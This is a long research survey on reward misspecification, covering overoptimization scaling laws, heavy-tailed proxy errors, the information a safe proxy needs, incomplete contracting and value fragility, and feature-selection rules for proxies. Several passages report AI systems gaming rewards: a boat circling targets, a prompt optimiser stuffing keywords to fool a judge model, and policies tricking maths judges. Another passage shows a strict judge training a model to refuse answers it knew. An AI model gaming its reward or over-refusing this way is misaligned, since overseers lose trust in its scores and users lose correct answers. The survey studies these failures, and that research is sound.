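Using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the gold score from declining and may have made the decline worse.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

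σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data limit the gain, and optimising further only risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum useful K from 8.7 to 13.3 and the largest possible gain from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 24%.

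They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold scores closely followed the square root of log M, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted about equally well, but M and √M fitted much worse. These tests selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy.

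### The geometry of the turning point

Karwowski and colleagues explain why true reward can rise and then fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The frequencies that policies can produce form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Expected return is linear in these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards disagree.

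Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose a robot has three hours a day. Cleaning a room takes two hours, and spraying it with air freshener takes one. The owner wants clean rooms (x), but the proxy is based on smell, so sprayed rooms (y) also earn some credit and the score is x + wy. The robot starts out idle, and training always moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it does more of both. Once its day is full, it can do more of one only by doing less of the other. An hour of cleaning earns 0.5 and an hour of spraying earns w, so if w is above 0.5, the robot replaces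 cleaning with spraying.

Now suppose the designer adds a dust sensor, which reduces the credit for spraying. The best possible result is an average of 1.5 clean rooms a day.

| Credit for a sprayed room, w | Angle between proxy and true reward | Regret when the day is full | Regret after full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 31° | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 22° | 0.25 | 0 |

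If training stops when the day is full, each improvement to the proxy lowers regret a little. Under full optimisation, regret stays the same as w falls from 1 to 0.6, then drops to zero by the time w reaches 0.4.

In small simulated worlds with randomly generated pairs of rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer chooses θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. Beyond that point, at least one reward within angle θ of the proxy would start to fall.

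This rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it sometimes stops training too early. In the robot example, if θ equals the true angle, the rule always stops training when the day is full. That avoids the worst outcome when w is 1 or 0.6, but leaves a regret of 0.25 when w is 0.4, where further training would have done no harm. The losses tended to be smaller at small angles, so a feature that brings the proxy closer to the true reward also tends to reduce the reward lost by stopping early. The designer still has to know how large the angle might be, because the rule gives no guarantee if θ is too small.

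### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers of language models usually rely on a KL penalty to limit optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but their true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

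Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally gives an answer that the proxy overrates enormously. To raise the average proxy score by at least 1 using only errors larger than t, it has to produce them about 1/t of the time. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and when it follows a standard normal distribution.

| Size of error, t | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal tail |
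|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 500 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can exploit more extreme errors with less KL divergence, because their rarity in the reference policy adds little to the divergence. With the normal tail, the KL divergence required quickly becomes too large. The χ² divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation bound rises about tenfold with each row even for the heavy tail, so limiting it would still restrain this policy.

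Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper bound. This can fail if the error depends on true reward. In their counterexample, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Its average error is zero at every level of true reward. But about one answer in a thousand scores above 6 because of noise, while only one in a billion has a true reward above 6. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields ordinary answers.

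Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. They suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues observed comes from a dependence between error and quality. Models also over-optimise rubric rewards, which fits this explanation because a score between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail.

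### What a new feature must do to the tail

Buckman and colleagues' bound suggests that a new feature makes strong optimisation safer by removing extreme overestimates rather than by reducing the typical error. Suppose the error is the sum of two independent parts, a normal one with a standard deviation of 3 and a heavy-tailed one with a standard deviation of 1. A feature that removes the normal part eliminates 90% of the error's variance and would look excellent on a test set, but it leaves the most extreme errors about as common as before. A feature that removes the heavy-tailed part eliminates only 10% of the variance but makes the KL penalty effective again.

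A new feature can also introduce a heavy tail. If a designer adds view counts to a quality rating out of ten, a few posts with millions of views will dominate the score. Capping the feature prevents this, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can itself misspecify the reward. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

The tail of the true reward matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses five combinations of tails for the true reward and the proxy's error, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern. When the true reward has the heavier tail, optimisation stays useful, because a very high proxy score usually reflects a very high true reward. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign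 Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the error and the true reward are linked, and a lighter error tail makes the true reward fall faster. So designers also need to check which kinds of answers the proxy overrates.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the strongest possible optimiser in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the best policy for a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for that policy to be safe.

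Marklund and colleagues define safety using two baselines. The first is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little good or harm. The second is the result when a highly capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward, which may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They assume that the second is much worse, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold v between the two.

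Let q be the average value under the best arbitrary reward plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and are also independent of what turns out to be attainable, a safe proxy must contain at least

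(1/p) · [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))] bits

The factor in square brackets grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable. For example, there might be a million possible environments, each making a different set of outcomes attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which environment is real, so in most of these sets, the outcome with the highest proxy reward has to be safe.

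If v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the factor in brackets is 0.5 · log₂(50) + 0.5 · log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so this requires at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in the largest dataset Aouad and colleagues used.

That is a lot of human labelling but only about 290 kilobytes of data, so these numbers alone don't rule out a safe proxy. The result depends mostly on p. Making outcomes ten times harder to attain multiplies the requirement by ten, while reducing q to 0.001 raises it by only 71%. Marklund and colleagues argue that real requirements are far larger. They suggest that for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts the bits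 needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. It reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare among all possible outcomes.

### Are outcomes really independent?

The bound assumes independence, which means that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Features are useful because outcomes with similar features have similar rewards, so the bound doesn't apply. If the true reward is a weighted sum of 100 known features, then 100 weights of 32 bits each, or 3,200 bits, specify it almost exactly for every outcome, however many outcomes there are.

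Marklund and colleagues give a partial answer. They divide outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The same bound then holds, except that p becomes the probability of attaining an outcome in a given group. They argue that this may not help much. If the result of each action is certain and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to attain than a single outcome, and the requirement stays at 2.3 million bits.

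The conclusion changes if attainability varies within groups. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has a 63% chance of being able to attain at least one outcome in a given group, and the requirement falls to 3.7 bits. Reality presumably lies between these extremes. A rich proxy is more likely to be safe if its features capture what makes outcomes good or bad and the agent can attain good combinations of those features in many ways.

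### A modest proxy for a limited agent

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent by penalising its KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. For any positive amount of information, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than any uninformed policy at some level of optimisation. When there are finitely many policies and outcomes, the only extra condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others in the real environment.

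The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist, but not how to find them. It doesn't guarantee that every modest proxy will work, but it fits the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, in which even imperfect proxies raised the gold score at first. A designer can get some value from an incomplete proxy by limiting the agent, and a richer proxy may make a looser limit safe. However, a limited agent can't deliver everything a more capable one could.

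### When a more accurate reward teaches more slowly

Under strong optimisation, a more accurate proxy has so far been at least as good as a less accurate one, but in a short training run it can be worse. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed of learning depends on reward variance, which measures how widely the scores differ among the answers a model is likely to give. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give all the likely ones almost the same score, which slows training. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold reduction in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer.

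One study trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several rewards, treating one strong reward model as the true reward. A proxy that ranked answers the same way as the true reward, but with smaller differences between their scores, raised true reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the proxies raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and sometimes reversed. After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of the two.

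Adding a feature that conflicts with an existing one, such as brevity alongside completeness, can reduce the reward's variance. If each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.8, their sum has a variance of only 0.4. The richer reward may be more accurate, but the lower variance may slow learning unless the developer rescales the reward. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

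Shang and colleagues explain why scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up learning. In their setting, the push towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.44, so the push towards the mediocre answer is about 26 times stronger than the push towards the best one. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and may take very long to switch to the best one. For the same reason, giving a bad answer a middling score can trap the model on that answer, even if the best answer still scores highest.

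The same problem can arise when a designer scores the parts of a task separately. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, giving either half credit for each constraint or credit only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with half credit but learned both with the stricter reward. When the constraints were about equally hard, either reward tended to work. In some other cases with unequal constraints, half credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, probably because the model almost never satisfied both constraints at first.

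Designers can't yet reliably predict these effects without running the training. Shang and colleagues adjusted the standard accuracy measure to ignore errors that are unlikely to do harm, and compared 13 reward models on each of four language models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

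## Why can designers not simply list everything they want?

Even the strongest optimiser would cause no regret if its proxy included everything the designer cares about, at the right weights. Economists and legal scholars have long studied the same ideal in contracts between people. A complete contract would set out what a worker earns for every action in every possible situation, so that the worker's interests matched the employer's exactly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that nobody can routinely write such contracts, and that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons.

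Even a simple contract has gaps. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the agreement covers neither case. People sometimes leave gaps deliberately because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later, much as a designer may release a system with a provisional reward and revise it. This is sensible only if mistakes made in the meantime are easy to undo.

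### Things nobody thinks of until they go wrong

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks the vase over because the reward counts only boxes. The designer had no reason to list vases, since the room had none during training. In another example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat circled a few targets to collect points without finishing the race. A designer can easily add a term for finishing after seeing this happen.

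A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, even if the contract paid only per box. Courts and customs add implied terms to human contracts, and the worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on rules and norms outside the reward written for a particular task.

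*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that for robots working in changing human environments, it is often unrealistic to assume that designers have specified the relevant features before deployment. Its method therefore uses people's spoken or written corrections to add features, and their demonstrations to learn how much each feature matters.

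Designers can also search for omissions in advance. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. In their dialogue, the models list what different people might want from a task, identify which of these objectives the system can measure, and turn those into code. This may catch a concern that a lone designer would forget, but it will miss any that neither model generates.

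### Things nobody can measure

A designer may know exactly what is missing and still be unable to score it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair. The shop can count repairs but can't easily tell whether a diagnosis was honest, so mechanics have a reason to sell repairs that customers don't need. Similarly, a designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to score how well the car accommodates other drivers to keep traffic flowing. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the reward for speed may have to be weaker than the designer would otherwise choose.

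They also consider rewarding a system for broader outcomes. An owner who can't specify everything a manager should do can sell the manager the firm, so that the manager bears the full consequences of each decision. Similarly, a photo-tagging system on a social network could be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue, staff retention and good publicity. Google's photo software once tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures, even if nobody had listed that error in advance.

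Such broad measures can reflect harms that no one foresaw, but they are hard to learn from. A single tag hardly affects a year's revenue, so the system would have trouble identifying which tags caused a loss. Company results also leave out harms to people who have no way to make the company pay for them.

### Features whose value depends on context

A weighted sum gives each feature the same weight everywhere, but how bad it is to break a vase depends on the situation. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot is carrying boxes of medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, so nobody would mind if it broke a vase on the way. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make their recovery less likely, perhaps the robot should go around it.

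A designer could handle this by giving the vase a separate weight in each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 produce more than a million. Most combinations wouldn't change the vase's weight, but the designer would have to work out which ones would. A general rule such as "change as little as possible" doesn't avoid the problem, because it would give the wrong answer in the medical case.

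### When one omission ruins the rest

Values can also depend on each other. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that leaving out a single value may make the future almost worthless. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire not to keep repeating the same thing. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it hasn't.

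The argument needs four premises:

- Human value has several parts, and some of them don't follow from the others.
- Losing certain parts makes the rest nearly worthless.
- A system with a slightly wrong goal gains enough control to push the future to whatever extreme that goal favours.
- Nothing restores the missing part, because a system that lacks a value has no reason to acquire it.

Omitting one attribute from the proxy can do much more harm when the true value depends on having all of them. In the recommender example, the true value was the sum of four attributes, so a proxy with three of them still achieved 17.32 out of 20. Suppose the true value is instead four times the geometric mean of the attributes, which is the fourth root of their product. The best outcome is still 20, with every attribute at 5. But any attribute missing from the proxy falls to zero, which makes the product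 zero, so regret is 20 whether the proxy includes one attribute or three. Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that some human values combine like this. He doesn't claim that all of them do, and the essay leaves most of the supporting argument to his earlier posts.

In the original comment thread, which survives under the title *What is human morals and metamorals?*, readers challenged the other premises. One agreed that relentlessly optimising an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single system gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over all others. Yudkowsky gave rough estimates of whether other minds would develop the missing values by themselves. He thought an evolved alien species had a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of human-style boredom and a low chance of a sense of humour. He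 thought a self-improving paperclip-maximising program also had a low chance of boredom.

Another reader doubted that the parts of human value are independent. The chess computer Deep Blue scored positions with a function of 8,000 parts, but anyone who knows that the aim is to win could build a new function that works. If human values also served one aim, a very short list would be enough. A later commenter replied that people care about the parts themselves, so losing friendship or curiosity would be bad even if a substitute served evolution's purposes equally well.

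People care about far more than their behaviour can reveal, but De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that their values have a generative structure, so an AI could infer some of them from others. For example, someone who wants a friend to recover from an operation will also want the hospital to have electricity. Such inference could shorten the list considerably, because designers could leave out everything people want only as a means to something else. Inference helps less with a value like boredom, if nothing else on the list implies it.

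### Concepts with no agreed match in the system's data

Even a complete list of values would be written in human concepts, and the designer would have to connect these to something the system represents. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is hard even to say what a correct connection would be. He starts by observing that people care about things they only infer, such as the happiness behind someone else's smile. People also want the other person to actually be happy, whatever they themselves believe. An AI may describe the world with quite different variables, none of which need correspond to happiness.

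Some human concepts correspond to nothing real. A person may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but an AI that knows there are no ghosts cannot satisfy that wish as stated.

Suppose an AI asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, and in some of these worlds a genocide is taking place in a remote country. People rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise they don't notice the genocide. The AI may then learn that people want mass killings kept out of the news. More rankings of the same kind won't correct this, because people can't tell a world with an unreported genocide from a world without one.

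Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of the resulting worlds is also a problem, because they can't predict all the consequences. They may even lack the concepts to do so, as someone in premodern times would if asked about genetic engineering. Observing what people choose isn't enough either. Most people care about the happiness of strangers whom their decisions will never affect, so their decisions can't reveal how much they care.

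Wentworth accepts that many concepts pick out real patterns. An observer who examines one tree learns a good deal about other trees, so even an alien that saw the world very differently would have reason to form the concept. The problem he raises is therefore most serious for concepts that are vague, mistaken or tied to a particular culture. One commenter on the essay points out that people often find that something they valued doesn't exist as they imagined it, and suggests that the AI could learn how they would want to revise their concepts when that happens, rather than settle these cases by a fixed rule.

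### Measures that lose their meaning once rewarded

A feature can be relevant and measurable when the designer chooses it, but stop being informative once a system optimises it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt to raise the scores a judge model gave to written rationales. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made every rationale begin with the same block of text, full of those words. Scores rose although the added text meant nothing, and a longer list of keywords would only have made the block longer.

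Testing the measure beforehand may not reveal the weakness. The developers had adjusted the judge on 15 software directories until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

### Do the checks multiply with every new tool?

The number of things to check may also grow faster than designers can write checks. Wang and Huang make this argument about AI agents that use tools, such as a search engine, a calendar and a payment system. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes the right search result to the payment system. If α is the share of pairs that interact, the number of qualities for T tools is at least

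N(T) = T + α · T(T − 1)/2

The number of pairs grows roughly as T². Wang and Huang argue that the evaluation budget won't keep up, because each new tool takes about as much work to connect as the last one but more work to test against all the existing tools. If the budget grows more slowly than T², the share of qualities that the evaluation covers tends to zero.

Suppose developers write three checks per tool. The table gives the highest possible coverage in two cases, one where half of all pairs of tools interact and one where each tool interacts with only five others.

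| Tools | Checks | Qualities, half of all pairs interact | Coverage | Qualities, five partners per tool | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 32.5 | 92% | 35 | 86% |
| 20 | 60 | 115 | 52% | 70 | 86% |
| 50 | 150 | 662.5 | 23% | 175 | 86% |
| 100 | 300 | 2,575 | 12% | 350 | 86% |

In the first case, developers with 100 tools would need about 24 checks per tool to keep coverage at 92%. In the second, three per tool are enough to keep coverage steady. The decline therefore depends on α staying the same as tools are added, which means each tool in a set of 100 interacts with about 50 others. That seems high for a typical agent, since tools like a calendar and an image editor rarely interact. But the formula ignores problems that arise only when three or more tools combine.

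Designers also probably don't need a separate check for every interaction. One check can cover many interactions, even if, as Wang and Huang reasonably assume, the quality of an interaction isn't fully determined by how well the agent uses each tool separately. If an agent books a trip with a search engine, a calendar and a payment system, checking that the traveller has the right ticket for the right day at the right price catches most errors in how the tools work together. Wang and Huang's objection that a single overall score covers only one dimension is debatable, for the reason given earlier.

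They acknowledge that effort on a covered quality may also improve an uncovered one. Falling coverage also doesn't always mean a larger loss, as the earlier example with ten dimensions showed. Their theory predicts that giving the same model more tools will lower the quality of whatever the evaluation leaves out, but they haven't tested this prediction.

### Do language models already know what people want?

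Most of these arguments predate capable language models, which can recognise many considerations that nobody wrote down. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this should change people's views on how hard it is to specify human values. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had described it as a serious problem, but GPT-4 generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant, even when they worded requests imprecisely. Barnett concludes that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

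Barnett distinguishes this from an AI that merely understands human values, since such an AI could lie or stay silent. GPT-4 states its judgements openly, in a form that another system could use as a reward. On this view, the complexity of human value shows only that designers should learn a reward instead of writing one by hand. He also argues that matching ordinary human judgement is good enough, because the earlier warnings were about systems that could not do even that.

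A judge of this kind would help with several of the obstacles above. A designer who never thought of vases could still use a model that has learned that people dislike having them broken and that a medical emergency matters more. Such a model also contains far more information than the example based on Marklund and colleagues' bound required. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that models acquire much of their competence in pretraining, before developers adjust their behaviour, so the main challenge is to draw it out reliably. Gunjal and colleagues found that a language model given a reference answer can write rubrics about as well as people, which also supports Barnett.

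### Knowing a value and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected superintelligent systems to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thinks the hard part is getting a value into the system's preferences, and that complexity makes this harder because more has to go right. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a drive vaguely related to a human concept wouldn't be enough, because caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target.

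Another critic compared Barnett's proposal to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is also easy to specify but doesn't make a powerful AI safe. Barnett's defenders objected that a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a language model built into the system could assess every decision with all the relevant information. Others doubted that anyone could tell whether GPT-4 only predicts human preferences or in some sense shares them.

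A year after his essay, Barnett said he had worded it carelessly. He restated its main point as one about behaviour, and didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argued that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, so the old fear of systems that pursue a flawed goal literally and to the extreme doesn't describe them well.

A model may fail to recognise a value in someone's choices even if it can use that value when told what it is. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, showed nine language models up to 40 choices by a user who always preferred, say, a harmless assistant with formal language to a fair one with informal language. They then swapped the styles and asked which assistant the user would choose. The models followed the underlying value in only 30% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. More examples made no difference,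 and telling the models to follow the value raised the figure only to 33%. But the models matched the values accurately when told which ones the options embodied.

This is a problem for rewards learned from choices, but less so for Barnett's proposal to ask the model directly. The test is also deliberately hard. Value and style fit the user's earlier choices equally well, so a model that follows style hasn't misread the evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models released in 2024 and early 2025, without training them further.

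### Training against a judge that knows the answer

Using a knowledgeable judge as a reward adds another step at which knowledge can get lost. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Answers the judge accepted earned 1, rejected answers 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At its normal setting, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore had it accept only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right.

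The stricter judge was slightly uncertain about the capitals of former states. It rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, for example, because it gave that answer only a 96% chance of being correct. The 750 training questions included twelve about such capitals that one of the models already answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, that model declined to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously named correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had declined to name. Training on the judge's score had taught the model to withhold answers that it could still produce and that the judge itself rated as probably correct.

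The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve it, because the judges shared the same doubts. In a separate test with a more lenient grader, changing only the twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Models trained with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused none of these capitals. A better judge can prevent this failure, but a small doubt about a whole category may do more damage than many isolated errors. If the same holds for values, a judge that is slightly too suspicious of one kind of request could teach a model to refuse nearly all of them.

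Strong optimisation can also find answers that a judge wrongly accepts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that read each solution but had no answer key. A 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of the smallest model's test answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, answer accuracy held steady, but late in training this judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers, including a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

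Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were fooled less in the end. Wang's largest judges had only 8 billion parameters, and much stronger ones may be harder to fool, although judges of similar size from different families varied widely. The risk also depends on how a designer uses the judge. Training that rewards thousands of answers for winning approval amounts to a search for the judge's mistakes, whereas a system that asks for a verdict on a single plan has had little opportunity to find them.

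## Which features should be added first, and what helps when some are missing?

Designers who can't list or score everything they want have to decide which features to include and how to limit the damage from leaving out the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives a rule for choosing features when a designer knows what matters but can include only part of it.

### Start with the most sensitive attribute

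The rule ranks attributes by sensitivity, the gain in true value U per unit of resource use C. Suppose the designer can include J attributes and picks the J most sensitive, each strictly more sensitive than any attribute left out. Suppose also that the proxy values them exactly as the true reward does when the others are held at their current levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 3) that any small enough change that raises this proxy also raises the true value.

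The theorem assumes an efficient system, meaning one that lowers a missing attribute only to free resources for an included one. A wasteful system could ruin everything else for a small gain in revenue. For the worst such system, no option is better for the designer than switching it off immediately (Proposition 3).

In the recommender example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. An attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the lowest attribute is always the most sensitive. Suppose revenue starts at 1, engagement and diversity at 3 each, and community well-being at 9. Revenue then has a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.17 for engagement and diversity and 0.06 for well-being. A designer who can include only one attribute should therefore choose revenue. The table shows what happens if the system keeps maximising revenue, taking resources from well-being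 first.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value | Most sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 16 | Revenue |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.54 | 17.54 | Revenue, engagement and diversity (tied) |
| 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 | Engagement and diversity |
| 9.06 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15.06 | Well-being |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Everything except revenue |

Revenue is the best choice only until it reaches 3. True value keeps rising for a while after that only because the system happens to take resources from well-being, the least sensitive attribute. If it took them from engagement instead, true value would start to fall immediately.

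The designer therefore has to keep changing the proxy. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement at each update if the system moves slowly enough that it never leaves the region where the current proxy is safe. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied. With one attribute in the proxy, the tie occurs here at a true value of 17.54, well below the best possible value of 20.

### Freezing everything else

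A designer could also forbid the system from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value (Proposition 2). This is safe but may achieve little. In the example, a system that can change only revenue can't raise it at all, because the other attributes already use the remaining resources.

Freezing works better when the designer also updates the proxy. In Proposition 5, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system freezes the others. The system moves resources from the less sensitive attribute to the more sensitive one, and the designer then picks a new pair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best possible state if U is concave and C is convex (roughly, if each further increase in an attribute adds no more utility than the last and takes at least as many resources).

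In the example, the designer first pairs revenue with well-being. Both end up at 6.40, and the true value rises from 16 to 18.81. Pairing engagement with revenue then brings both to 5 and the true value to 19.40. Finally, pairing diversity with well-being brings those two to 5 and the true value to 20, the best result. The proxy never includes more than two attributes at a time.

However, the designer still has to know about all four attributes to rank them by sensitivity, and the system has to be able to hold some of them constant. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to be difficult.

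### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design can help even when the designer has overlooked something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the method with a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt, but which later encounters lava. In a world without lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it heavily produce the same behaviour, so the designer may have written the first but meant the second.

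The method works as follows:

1. The robot works out how it would behave under the written reward in the training environment, and records the feature totals of that behaviour, m.
2. For each candidate set of true weights w, it calculates the true reward of that behaviour, w·m.
3. It turns these values into probabilities: probability of w ∝ prior probability of w × exp(β w·m)/Z(w).
4. In a new environment, it draws a sample of likely weights and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

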